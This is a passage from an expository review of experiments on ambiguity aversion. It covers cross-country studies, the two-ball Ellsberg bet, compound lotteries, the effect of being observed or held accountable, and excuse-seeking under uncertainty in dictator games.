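Among all subjects, only the bet closest to Ellsberg's produced aversion, and it was mild, with the median subject finding the unknown chance as good as a known chance of 48%. When Kocher and colleagues pooled the direct choices from the four bets, they found no preference for either the known or the unknown chance. The fourfold pattern appears clearly in the last column, but each percentage there comes from only 17 to 26 people.

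The neutral group is large partly because the list was coarse. Its steps were 5 percentage points apart for the even-chance bets, so someone who would accept a known 46% in place of the unknown chance still counted as near neutral. In the last row, 39 of the 48 near-neutral subjects had chosen the unknown odds when asked directly, which suggests that many of them had a preference too slight for the list to detect. The safer conclusion is that most subjects had weak attitudes, rather than none.

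The three remaining bets could end in either a gain or a loss of €10, as many real investments can. With even chances, 66% chose the known odds, but the list showed no significant aversion. When subjects had one chance in ten of winning €10 and would otherwise lose €10, 67% chose the unknown odds, and the list showed the same preference. Unknown odds seem to offer some hope to someone who will probably lose.

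### Thirty countries

l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, found more aversion and much less seeking. They ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The known urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The unknown urn also held eight balls with numbers from 1 to 8, but some numbers could be missing and others repeated. Students stated certainty equivalents for bets on both urns, with chances of winning or losing up to €20 that ranged from 1/8 to 7/8.

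The researchers subtracted the certainty equivalent of the unknown bet from that of the known one and divided by the difference between the two possible payments. If a student valued a chance of €20 at €11 with known odds and at €9 with unknown odds, the result would be 0.1, which is like giving up 10 percentage points of winning probability to avoid the ambiguity. The average was about 8 points for gains and about 3 points for losses. Students in every country were averse on average for gains. For losses, the researchers could not distinguish the students' attitude from neutrality in Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom, and students in Nigeria were ambiguity seeking.

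Aversion to unknown odds of a gain grew with the chance of winning, consistent with the fourfold pattern, but students showed no significant ambiguity seeking even when the chance was 1/8. This may be because they valued the known and unknown urns in separate parts of the experiment, and people react more strongly to ambiguity when they compare the two directly. The stakes may also matter, since in a related study ambiguity seeking at small chances began to appear only when the researchers doubled the prizes.

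Individual answers were very noisy. One bet offered a 1/8 chance of €20 and otherwise nothing, and another was nearly identical but paid €5 instead of nothing. A student who disliked ambiguity in one should have disliked it in the other, yet the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. For a similar pair with a 7/8 chance of €20, it was 0.53. Some of this noise comes from the method, because the measure is a difference between two answers and includes the errors in both. But the students' sex, age, grades, field of study and cultural attitudes explained only about 3% of the differences between individuals. A country's average attitude was much easier to predict, and students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguity over gains.

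### Two comparisons instead of one

Binmore and colleagues expected to find substantial aversion and wanted to know which rule described it best. They used Ellsberg's single urn, with cards in place of balls, and varied the share of red cards. The other cards were black or white in unknown proportion. Each subject made two kinds of comparison:

- a bet on red (known odds) against a bet on black (unknown odds)
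- a bet on black or white (known odds) against a bet on red or white (unknown odds)

For each comparison, Binmore and colleagues narrowed down the share of red cards at which the subject was indifferent. Someone who treats black and white as equally likely is indifferent in both comparisons when one third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse subject still prefers red in the first comparison when its share is slightly below one third. In the second, the same subject still chooses black or white when the share of red is slightly above one third, even though the extra red cards make that bet less likely to win. The researchers counted a subject's answers as strongly averse only if they showed both preferences.

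Simple neutrality predicted the answers better than any other rule. About a third of the observations fell in the four cells around the neutral point of a 64-cell grid, where random answers would put about 6%. Maxmin, applied to every mixture the subject could not rule out, did very badly. A model in which every subject starts out neutral and sometimes departs from neutrality by mistake fit the data well. In that model, subjects make the choice neutrality requires 90% of the time when an ambiguity-averse person would also make it, and 80% of the time when an ambiguity-seeking person would. The 10-point difference represents ambiguity aversion. A version of the model without that difference passed one statistical test but failed a stricter one.

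Requiring two signs of aversion explains part of the contrast with other studies. In the third version of the experiment, 73% of observations would have counted as strongly averse on the red-or-black comparison alone, but only 48% on the other comparison alone. A neutral subject had to fall either above or below one third, so even a fully neutral group could produce figures near 50%. The researchers also tried to prevent suspicion by counting out the cards in front of the subjects, using a shuffling machine, and having a subject turn over the winning card. They paid for two bets drawn by lot, and random payment may lower measured aversion.

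Wording may have mattered too. In the first version, run at Harvard, the screen described a bet on black or white as "not red", while in the second, run in London, it named both colours. The bets were logically the same, but the answers differed significantly. The London subjects were also about seven years younger on average and more often students, so the difference could be due to either the wording or the subjects.

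### Fifty choices per person

A few noisy answers cannot show whether someone follows a consistent rule. Dembo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 subjects each made 50 choices. In each round, the subject divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in a different state, and exactly one of the three states would occur. The second state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Prices changed at random from round to round, and the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round.

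Ellsberg's paradox can appear here as a pattern of purchases. In a round where the first asset is the cheapest and the third the most expensive, a subject might buy more of the second asset than of the first. Someone who acts on a single probability for each state would do this only if they thought the first state's probability was below 1/3. If the prices of the first and third assets are then swapped and the subject buys more of the second asset than of the third, which is now the cheapest, they must also think the third state's probability is below 1/3. The two probabilities cannot both be below 1/3, because they add up to 2/3. An ambiguity-averse subject can also avoid ambiguity altogether by holding equal amounts of the first and third assets.

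Hardly anyone makes 50 choices without some contradiction, so Dembo and colleagues measured how large the contradictions were. Suppose a subject with $100 to spend buys portfolio X when portfolio Y would have cost $95, and in another round with the same budget buys Y when X would have cost $90. The two purchases imply opposite rankings of X and Y. If we shrink both budgets to just under $95, the contradiction disappears, because the subject could no longer have afforded Y in the round when they bought X. This subject's consistency score is 0.95, which means inconsistent choices wasted at most 5% of the budget.

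The same method can test a particular theory by shrinking the budgets until some version of the theory fits all 50 choices. A theory that allows more kinds of behaviour always scores at least as high as any of its special cases. The table shows how many subjects scored above each of three thresholds.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, probability 1/3 for each state | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
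| Kinked model, best alpha for each subject | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Single probability of 1/3 for each state, without expected utility | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Better of the kinked model and the single probability | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Upper limit for any kinked or smooth model | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The kinked model scored higher than the single-probability theory for 66 subjects (42.9%) and lower for 69 (44.8%), and the two tied for the other 19. The kinked model also allows for ambiguity seeking, and one model can outscore the other by a tiny margin, so these figures are not counts of averse and neutral people. The single-probability theory is broader than Savage's, since it lets people depart from expected utility as long as they treat the three states alike.

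Alpha is a better guide to the strength of the attitude. In this version of the model, the unknown probabilities can be any values that add up to 2/3, and an alpha of 1/2 is neutral. The median was just above 1/2, and nearly all subjects were below 0.65. A person with an alpha of 0.55 values an asset that pays only in the first state as if that state's probability were 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.30, instead of 1/3. When several values of alpha fitted equally well, the researchers recorded the one nearest to 1/2, which pulls the results towards neutrality. Still, there is no sign that many people behave like maxmin bettors.

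Some subjects, however, were strongly averse to ambiguity. One held nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets in almost every round. This subject's choices scored only 0.660 under expected utility, compared with 0.852 under the kinked model and an upper limit of 0.928 for any model of this kind.

Random error would not easily produce these results. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who treated the three states alike apart from random mistakes, and matched them to real subjects with the same single-probability scores. Allowing for ambiguity attitudes improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones. The researchers also compared the 154 subjects with 168 others who made the same kind of choices with all three probabilities known. The two groups were about equally consistent, and expected utility fitted them about equally well. So unknown odds led some people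 to choose in ways that no single probability can explain, but did not make people choose more erratically.

### Suspicion that someone knows the odds

People who consistently choose known odds over unknown ones may not prefer known odds for their own sake. In many experiments the researcher knows what is in the urn, or subjects may suspect so. Refusing to bet against someone better informed is usually sensible, and people may carry the habit into the laboratory. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, tried to remove this reason for caution while leaving the odds unknown.

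In Chen's first experiment, 418 people took part in 16 sessions in Zurich. Each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, and this choice did not affect their own payment. They could then bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, or on which symbol most of the other participants had sent. A winning bet paid €4. Nobody, including the experimenter, knew the odds for the symbols. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on symbols were more popular than bets on the coin.

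The majority rule makes this result less striking than it looks. If 27 other people each choose the heart with probability 0.6, the heart wins the majority vote roughly 85% of the time, so even a mild hunch about what others will choose is a good reason to prefer the symbols. Participants did tend to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent. Chen's second experiment reduced the problem by filling a virtual urn with the other participants' symbols and drawing one at random, so a symbol with a 60% share had only a 60% chance of being drawn. Participants again leaned towards the symbols, and this time their rewards depended on which bet they chose.

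The experiments do not establish that participants were ambiguity seeking, because people who are neutral about ambiguity but have hunches would make the same choices. Chen also allows that participants may have been slightly averse but thought the symbols offered better odds. The results are evidence against an aversion strong enough to outweigh a modest hunch.

Other evidence on suspicion is mixed. Binmore and colleagues cite a study by Briony Pulford in which subjects became more averse after the researcher drew attention to possible deceit. In an experiment that Chen describes, fellow subjects filled the urn and the aversion disappeared. But Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets filled theirs using a device in which balls bounced off nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most subjects were still averse, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that Oechssler and Roomets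 told subjects the device was meant to make the contents unpredictable, which may have hinted that they should avoid that urn. Kocher and colleagues also kept the experimenters ignorant of the contents and let subjects choose their colour, and 61% still chose the known odds on the bet closest to Ellsberg's. Suspicion probably increases the aversion in some experiments, but it cannot explain all of it.

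### Trouble with two-stage odds

Another explanation is that people struggle with, or dislike, odds that come in stages. In a compound lottery, one lottery decides which other lottery a person will play. Suppose a random draw decides how many of an urn's 100 balls are red, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, and someone then bets on the colour of a ball drawn from that urn. The person knows all the probabilities, so the bet involves no ambiguity. The chance of winning is exactly 1/2, just as it is with an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls. To see this, the person has to combine the two stages, which economists call reducing the lottery.

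Yoram Halevy's *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007) tested whether people's reactions to ambiguity are linked to their reactions to compound lotteries. Subjects valued bets on four urns: one with known contents, one with unknown contents, and two that involved compound lotteries. Different theories predict different rankings of the four, so Halevy could match each subject to a theory. According to Dembo and colleagues, each theory he considered fitted some subjects, but none fitted all of them. Chen reports that subjects who were neutral to ambiguity typically reduced the compound lotteries correctly, while those who reacted to ambiguity almost always failed to. A compound lottery lowered what subjects would pay by about as much as unknown odds did. When Ben Gillen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 and corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two reactions was close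 to 1.

This could mean that ambiguity aversion is largely a mistake. Subjects may value an unfamiliar bet less because it is hard to work out, whether the odds are unknown or only complicated. But someone could also understand the arithmetic and still dislike not knowing which urn they will face. In the smooth model, too, an averse person does not combine the two stages of their own uncertainty. Even a strong correlation cannot separate these explanations. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that 80% of subjects stayed averse to ambiguity even after the researchers explained Ellsberg's paradox to them, which is hard to attribute to a simple mistake.

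### A bet that unknown odds can only improve

*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) uses a bet in which caution about bad odds is no reason to avoid the unknown urn. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. A person draws a ball from one urn, puts it back, and draws again from the same urn. The person wins if both balls are the same colour.

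Let *p* be the share of red balls. The chance of drawing red twice is *p*², and the chance of drawing blue twice is (1 − *p*)². The chance of winning is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)².

The last term is a square, so it is never negative. If the unknown urn is evenly divided, the chance of winning is 1/2, the same as for the known urn, and any other mixture gives a higher chance. With 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If all the balls are the same colour, the bet is certain to win. Even a maxmin bettor therefore has no reason to prefer the known urn. The same is true under the other models in the previous section, provided the bettor understands that both balls come from one urn whose contents stay the same.

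Jabarian and Lazarus recruited an online sample of Americans representative in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed attention and consistency checks. The prize was $3, and subjects stated a certainty equivalent for each bet, usually twice. In the comparison behind the paper's headline figure, 55% valued a single draw from the known urn, with a 50% chance of winning, more highly than two draws from the unknown urn. They valued the single draw at $1.18 on average and the two draws at $1.01.

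That comparison changes two things at once, because the bet with unknown odds also has the more complicated rule. A later version of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) reports the result when both bets use two draws. In that case, 45% of subjects preferred the known urn, and subjects valued it 8.5% more on average. The 45% figure is the fairer measure of how many people avoid unknown odds that can only help them. It is still a large share, and the preference conflicts with monotonicity, which all four models in the previous section require.

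The researchers argue that misunderstanding is not the main reason. They gave 179 of the subjects a range for the number of red balls in the unknown urn. On average, these subjects valued the two-ball bet at 99 cents when the range was 40 to 60, $1.32 when it was 60 to 100, and $2.08 when it was 95 or more. So they could see that a lopsided urn was better. But this is easier to see when the urn is known to be mostly red than when nobody knows which colour is more common. These subjects avoided the unknown urn about as much as the others did, though only half of them had seen the easier bets first.

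Another of the researchers' own bets gives stronger evidence of confusion. Subjects valued a two-ball bet on an urn filled by the compound lottery described earlier, in which every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Averaging the formula over the 101 possible mixtures gives a 67% chance of winning, well above the 50% of a single draw from the known urn. Yet subjects valued this bet about as low as the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. Dislike of unknown odds cannot explain that, because the odds were known. Subjects who undervalue a good bet because it is complicated would probably undervalue the similar bet on the unknown urn too.

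Across subjects, reluctance to take the two-ball bet on the unknown urn correlated 0.95 with reluctance to take a one-ball compound lottery. The researchers measured both against the same single draw from the known urn, which can raise the correlation, but the result agrees with Halevy's.

Some subjects may also have thought that the contents of the unknown urn could change between draws. If the first ball comes from an urn that is 70% red and the second from one that is 30% red, the chance of a match is only 42%, and ordinary ambiguity aversion would be enough to explain the choice. Jabarian and Lazarus tested for this mistake by offering 192 subjects a bet with one ball from each of two unknown urns, filled separately. Subjects valued it about the same as a bet on two draws from one unknown urn, so the researchers could not rule out the mistake.

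Together, these experiments make it unlikely that most measured aversion is a settled taste. Some of it is caution about better-informed opponents, and some is difficulty with complicated odds. But a minority in Dembo and colleagues' data avoided ambiguity round after round, in a task where unknown odds could hurt as well as help. A taste for known odds is a natural explanation, though their choices do not show why they avoided ambiguity.

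### Checking a claimed attitude against past choices

These findings make a feigned attitude hard to expose. Suppose Anna tells a seller that unknown odds put her off, and the seller discovers that she bought raffle tickets last month without knowing the odds. The purchase does not prove that she is lying, because a raffle offers a small chance of a gain, where ambiguity seeking is common, while the seller's offer may involve a moderate chance. Kocher and colleagues gave each subject only one kind of bet, so their results do not show that the same person's attitude changes with the kind of bet. But l'Haridon and colleagues gave the same students bets with several chances of winning or losing, and on average the students became more averse to ambiguity over gains as the chance of winning rose.

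Choices over very similar bets would be better evidence, but a few of them would not be enough. When answers to two nearly identical questions correlate at 0.24, many honest people will look ambiguity-averse on one and neutral or seeking on the other. A difference in wording, or in how much Anna trusted whoever set the odds, could also change her choices. For the same reasons, one or two cautious choices in her past would do little to confirm her claim.

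Many choices of the same kind give better evidence. Dembo and colleagues repeatedly drew half of each subject's 50 choices at random. For 140 of the 154 subjects, they could reliably tell whether ambiguity attitudes or inconsistency accounted for more of the departure from expected utility. The seller is unlikely to have a record like that. If Anna knew a test was coming, she could also fake the pattern by always buying equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets, which takes no skill. The record would be most useful if she had made the choices before she had any reason to pretend.

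## Experiments on observed and private choices

Some people may choose known odds, as Anna might with her employer's money, so that others will blame a loss on bad luck rather than bad judgement.

If this is the motive, Ellsberg's choices need not conflict with Savage's theory. Suppose a risk-neutral bettor thinks red and black are equally likely in Urn I, but feels that the embarrassment of losing on it is as bad as losing $20. Losing on Urn II causes no embarrassment. A bet on either colour from Urn I is then worth

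1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $20 = $40,

while a bet on Urn II is worth $50. The bettor prefers Urn II for both colours and still assigns each colour a single probability of 1/2. The contradiction depended on each bet having only two outcomes, and here there are three: a win, an excusable loss and an embarrassing loss. This bettor should stop avoiding Urn I once nobody else can tell whether the bet was lost.

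### Onlookers and justification

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations of ambiguity aversion in five experiments. Only the expectation that others would evaluate their decision affected what subjects chose. On this explanation, people take the option that seems easiest to justify. Subjects avoided ambiguity more when more people were watching. Expecting to judge the decision themselves later made no difference, and the researchers found no support for the idea that subjects thought the bag with unknown contents was biased against them.

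This explanation assumes that onlookers think less of a bet on unknown odds, and it is not obvious why they should. Hayley Jach raised the point when she reviewed Yiu and Feldman's plan to repeat the 1986 study. Yiu and Feldman answered in their *Reply to decision letter #175* (2022) that known probabilities seem easier to justify and that social norms favour predictable choices. According to research cited in *Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008), most people consider the known odds the better bet and correctly expect others to think so too. Fear of blame can therefore strengthen a common dislike of unknown odds, but it doesn't explain why onlookers share that dislike. They may be applying a rule from ordinary life, where failing to find out the odds is often careless.

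### A prize that only the subject can judge

Trautmann and colleagues first tested the effect of accountability in a classroom. They gave 41 students a hypothetical choice between a 50% chance of €15 and a €16 bet on a bag with unknown contents. The extra euro gave anyone who was indifferent between the two bets a reason to take the unknown one. Nineteen students first had to write down their names and email addresses, and read that a researcher might ask them to explain their choice. Of these, 15 (79%) chose the known odds, compared with 11 of the 22 students (50%) who gave no personal details.

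The groups were small. The difference between them has a p-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test, for a difference in the predicted direction only, and about 0.06 on a two-sided test. Even when choosing anonymously, half of the students gave up the extra euro to avoid the unknown bag. The researchers suggest that just imagining a loss in front of others can be embarrassing. This explanation may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any remaining aversion to an imaginary audience.

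The main experiment dealt with this problem by hiding which result counted as a loss. When the prize is money, everyone knows which result the subject wanted. Trautmann and colleagues instead offered 140 Dutch students one of two DVDs, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*, each worth €7. In an earlier survey of 50 students, 70% had a strong preference between the films, and the preference did not depend on gender, so an experimenter could not easily guess which film a subject preferred. Every subject received one of the films, and nobody else could tell whether it was the one they wanted unless they said which they preferred.

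The lottery worked as follows.

1. The subject put a sticker with a cross on one DVD and a sticker with a circle on the other, in whichever way they liked.
2. They drew a card from one of two stacks. Each card listed the numbers 1 to 6, with a cross or a circle beside each number.
3. Cards in the risky stack always had three crosses and three circles. Cards in the ambiguous stack had anywhere from zero to six crosses, and the subject did not know how many.
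4. The subject rolled a die, found the symbol beside that number, and took the DVD with the matching sticker.

In two of the four treatments, subjects began by writing down their preferred film in front of the experimenter, while in the other two they kept their preference to themselves. Within each pair, one treatment offered both stacks on equal terms. In the other, subjects received €10 and had to buy a card, which cost €9.70 from the risky stack and €9.20 from the ambiguous one. The table gives the share of subjects who chose the risky stack.

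| Who knew the preferred film | Same price | Ambiguous card 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and experimenter | 65% of 40 | 43% of 30 |
| Subject only | 33% of 40 | 17% of 30 |

Keeping the preference private lowered the share choosing known odds by about 31 percentage points across the four treatments, with a standard error of 8 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 47 points, so its direction is much clearer than its size. On average, subjects valued getting their preferred film rather than the other one at €2.19. For a risk-neutral subject with that valuation, paying 50 cents to avoid the ambiguous card is equivalent to lowering the chance of getting the preferred film by 23 percentage points. Thirteen of the 30 subjects who had announced their preference paid the 50 cents, compared with 5 of the 30 who had not.

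Trautmann and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion disappeared entirely when nobody could judge the result. This is true on average, but those five subjects still paid to avoid the unknown odds, and none of them was indifferent between the films. The 33% figure is also lower than the blame hypothesis predicts. If only fear of blame mattered, subjects with private preferences would have had no reason to favour either stack at equal prices, yet two thirds chose the ambiguous one. The researchers suggest curiosity about the cards or the pleasure of gambling as explanations. Either could also have influenced the observed subjects but been outweighed by fear of blame.

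Privacy may have changed more than the fear of blame. It also removes a reason for suspicion, because an experimenter who doesn't know which film a subject wants cannot rig the draw against them. But subjects had little reason for suspicion anyway, since they attached the stickers and rolled the die themselves, and the experimenter gained nothing from either result. Trautmann and colleagues also reject self-reproach as an explanation, because subjects always knew whether they had won. This argument is weaker. People can more easily change their minds about a preference they haven't written down, so privacy may also have protected subjects from their own criticism.

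### Who got the film they wanted?

After the draw, Trautmann and colleagues asked the subjects with private preferences which film they preferred. Forty of those who had chosen the ambiguous stack named a film, and 26 of them named the one they had just won. With even odds, the expected number is 20.

This excess could be chance, since the p-value is 0.04 on a one-sided test and about 0.08 on a two-sided one. The researchers found no such excess among subjects who had chosen the risky stack, and they infer that losing on unknown odds is more embarrassing than losing on known odds. But only 14 of those subjects named a preference, and 8 of them (57%) had won that film. The gap between 65% and 57% is far too small to show that the two groups behaved differently.

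If the excess is real, some subjects may have come to prefer the film they got and answered honestly, even if they had wanted the other one before the draw. Others may have known that they had lost and named the film they got to look successful, which was easy because nobody could check. Trautmann and colleagues see the answers as justification prompted by the fear of being judged, but the data don't show whether subjects changed their taste or just gave a convenient answer. Having subjects write their preference in a sealed note before the draw would show whether they had won more often than expected. Privately offering to swap films afterwards would help to show whether those who changed their answer had also changed their taste.

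The researchers also asked whether the experimenter could have guessed the preferred film. Of the 17 subjects who had taken the risky bet, 5 thought so, compared with 4 of the 51 who had taken the ambiguous one. This fits the blame hypothesis, since subjects who thought their preference was obvious had more reason to fear being judged. But the result depends on only nine people, who answered after the draw.

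In a third experiment, 63 subjects filled in a questionnaire about how much they feared other people's disapproval. In groups of four to six, they then bet for €15 on either a bag with known odds or one with unknown odds, and the experimenter read their choices aloud. Overall, 73% chose the known odds. Subjects also said how much they would pay for each bet. The more fearful half would pay €2.91 more for the known odds than for the unknown ones, and the less fearful half €1.28 more. These payments were hypothetical, however, and the two halves did not differ significantly in their choices: 78% of the more fearful half and 68% of the less fearful half chose the known odds. Everyone was observed, so the experiment could not show whether the fearful subjects would have been less averse to unknown odds in private.

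### Talking a partner round

Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, studied what happens when people have to discuss their choices. Their 272 subjects could bet $10 on whether a slip drawn from an envelope of 36 would be red, green or blue. They knew how many slips were red, which varied from 9 to 14, but not how the rest were divided between green and blue. Someone neutral to ambiguity switches to red at about 12 red slips, and someone averse switches earlier. When subjects bet alone, 60% were neutral, 8% were averse, 12% were ambiguity-seeking, and the rest followed no coherent pattern.

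The researchers then paired subjects, usually one neutral and one not, and let them talk before betting again. In some sessions, partners who made the same choices for all six envelopes received an extra $1.25 on a winning bet. The researchers meant this bonus to be too small to make anyone agree without being persuaded. With 11 red slips, a neutral subject thinks green wins with probability 12.5/36 and red with probability 11/36. Switching to red is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the prize by more than 12.5/11 − 1, or 13.6%, and the bonus raised it by 12.5%.

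But this calculation covers one envelope at a time, while the bonus applied to whichever envelope the die selected. If two partners disagree only about the envelope with 11 red slips, the neutral partner loses about 7 cents on average by giving way and gains about 44 cents in expected bonus. Subjects could therefore profit by agreeing without changing their minds, which may explain part of the rise in agreement from 30.5% without the bonus to 84% with it.

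The bonus explains less about which partner gave way. The table shows the number of attitude changes, with and without the bonus, in pairs that included a neutral subject.

| Partner's attitude | Partner became neutral | Neutral subject adopted partner's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 9 | 10 |
| Seeking | 22 | 9 |
| Incoherent | 28 | 18 |

Neutral subjects persuaded many ambiguity seekers but had no advantage over averse partners. The share of averse subjects rose slightly, from 8% to 10%. The first row has only 19 changes, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. Still, there is no sign that averse people readily give up the attitude when someone questions it.

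Conversation did not reliably make people more cautious either. The published version, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, reports that conversation had no effect on behaviour when participants had no incentive to persuade. People may not worry much about a partner seeing their choice if the partner has no stake in the result.

Aversion may also have been low because subjects could choose a colour. In another experiment, Charness and colleagues made 132 other subjects choose between red and one named alternative, first blue and then green. About 24% looked averse in each round, and 19% did in both. The researchers suspect that people worry more about a rigged draw when someone else picks the colour.

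### Later tests of being watched

Several later studies support the blame hypothesis, though not all of them test it directly. Muthukrishnan, Wathieu and Xu (2009), in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Preference for Established Brands*, found more ambiguity aversion when subjects expected others to evaluate their choices between lotteries. The same subjects then more often chose established brands over less established ones with better features. This carryover to a different kind of choice suggests that subjects were not merely feigning aversion for one bet.

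Responsibility for other people's money seems to have a similar effect. Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, had students choose between a €20 bet on an urn with a known 45% chance of winning and the same bet on an urn with unknown contents. Students chose once for themselves and once in a group of three, where the choices of one member, two members or the majority decided the bet for everyone. Group members could not talk to each other. Most students showed the same attitude both times, but those responsible for others tended to be more averse to ambiguity. Either fear of blame or ordinary care with other people's money would explain this.

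*Young adults gamble less when observed by peers* (2018) reports that young adults became more averse to ambiguity when someone of a similar age watched them. But *An experimental study of adolescent behavior under peer observation* (Tymula, 2019) found no effect on adolescents' attitudes to risk or ambiguity in two laboratory experiments. Age may explain the difference, or the effect may be unreliable. Being watched did make the adolescents more impatient and less consistent. In studies that use only one or two choices per person, inconsistent answers can look like a change of attitude.

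Yiu (2022) followed up the 1986 study in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, analysing answers from 804 Americans recruited online. The follow-up found support for evaluation by others as a reason for the aversion, but also for two rival reasons, expected regret and the belief that the unknown bag is biased against the player. The plan was to measure evaluation by others with a rating of how justifiable a choice would be. Such a rating can show that people think known odds are easier to defend, but not that an audience changes what they choose.

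An audience's own tastes may matter too. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others accounts for risky decision-making under social observation*, an experiment on risk, people chose the gamble less often when a partner they knew to be cautious was watching, and somewhat more often when the partner liked risk. If ambiguity works the same way, an audience that admires bold bets could make people seek unknown odds. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* reports that subjects' attitudes to ambiguity moved towards those of the person they observed, whether averse or seeking, and did so again in a preregistered replication. But copying someone is different from fearing their criticism. An earlier experiment with people aged 14 to 22 also found that others' choices changed tolerance for risk but not for ambiguity.

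### Defending a choice without lying

These studies make fear of blame a credible cause of some ambiguity aversion, but not all of it. The DVD experiment is the strongest evidence because it hid whether the subject had lost, which is harder to do when the prize is money. If its percentages held exactly for a larger group, at least 32 of every 100 people would choose known odds when the experimenter knew which DVD they preferred and unknown odds when that preference was private. The experiment can't identify these people because each subject took part in only one treatment.

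These people are not necessarily lying, because they do prefer the known odds when they have to answer for the result. If Anna tells her employer that she was uncomfortable with the unknown odds, that may also be true, though she has left out the reason. She may not know that she would choose differently in private.

The DVD experiment could not detect a feigned aversion, because the researchers compared choices without asking subjects what they would have chosen in private. A researcher could ask observed subjects that question and then let them choose again with the result hidden. If the second choice did not match the answer, this would show that the answer was wrong, but the researcher would still need evidence that the subject knew it was wrong when giving it.

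## Giving experiments: unknown odds as an excuse

People may want to excuse a selfish choice to themselves as well as to onlookers. In 2007 the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested how generosity changes when an excuse is available. They used the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how much each of two people receives. Dictators could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Only 26% took the $6.

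A second group of dictators also chose between $6 and $5 but did not know what the other person would receive. Either the payments were the same as before, or the other person's payments were swapped, which made taking $6 better for both people. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. About half did not click, and all of those took the $6. When taking $6 left the other person with only $1, 63% of dictators took it.

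Dana and colleagues called this freedom to be selfish without feeling selfish "moral wiggle room". Their main comparison involved only 35 people, but Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated it with 213 students and a children's hospital as the recipient in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (2022). The share taking $6 rose from 17% to 55%, almost the same increase as in the original.

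These dictators chose not to remove the uncertainty, but donors often can't remove it. They may not know how likely a charity is to waste their money, and can only decide how much weight to give that possibility, which they could use as an excuse not to give.

### Why giving less is not enough

Even an honest donor may give less under uncertainty, because a gift that might not arrive is worth less to them. To show that donors are using uncertainty as an excuse, a researcher has to find more reluctance than this explains.

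Uncertainty reduces giving in many experiments. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating Risk*, found that dictators generally gave less when the recipient faced risk. But people also give less under uncertainty when they have nothing to gain from it. In Cettolin and Riedl's *Justice under Uncertainty* (2013), participants divided money between other people and could not keep any of it. They divided it equally when the results were certain, but gave less to recipients who faced more uncertainty.

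Other kinds of uncertainty make people more generous. *If the worst comes to the worst* reports that dictators mostly gave more to a recipient whose other earnings were uncertain than to one whose other earnings were fixed at the same average. The dictators were especially concerned that the recipient might leave with nothing. So a researcher has to measure how an honest donor would respond to uncertainty rather than assume it.

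In *Actions and the self*, Regner and Matthey (2017) avoided the problem by making the cost of a gift uncertain along with its benefit. Their 128 students played a game in which one player could send the other up to €10. The researchers tripled this amount, and the second player decided how much to return. Second players named a separate amount for a return that had a 100%, 90% or 80% chance of going through, and half of the sessions added a 50% chance. If the return failed, the second player kept everything.

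The sure-thing principle implies that the chance of failure should not affect the amount, because the amount makes no difference when the return fails. Yet many players changed the amount, and twice as many lowered it as raised it. Those who raised it may have been compensating for possible failures, or taking a cheap opportunity to feel generous. Those who lowered it seem to have used the possible failure as an excuse. But the players knew all the odds, so this experiment concerns risk and not ambiguity.

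### A favourable view of unknown odds

In the dictator game in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010), dictators chose between a fairly equal division and an unfair one that gave them more and gave the recipient a lottery over smaller amounts. The recipient's lottery had known even odds for some dictators and unknown odds for others. The real chances were the same, but dictators chose the unfair division more often when the odds were unknown.

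Ordinary ambiguity aversion would have had the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfair division gives the recipient an even chance of $3 or nothing, worth $1.50 on average. If the chance were unknown, a dictator who dislikes ambiguity might treat it as 40%. The lottery would then seem worth only $1.20, and the unfair division would be harder to defend. A dictator who wants the extra money would find it more convenient to treat the chance as 60%, which makes the lottery seem worth $1.80. The excuse in this experiment is therefore a favourable view of ambiguity.

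Dictators' estimates fit this explanation. When Haisley and Weber asked how much recipients would get on average, dictators gave inflated answers under ambiguity. *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), an earlier version of the study, reports that the bias persisted even though dictators could earn money for accuracy.

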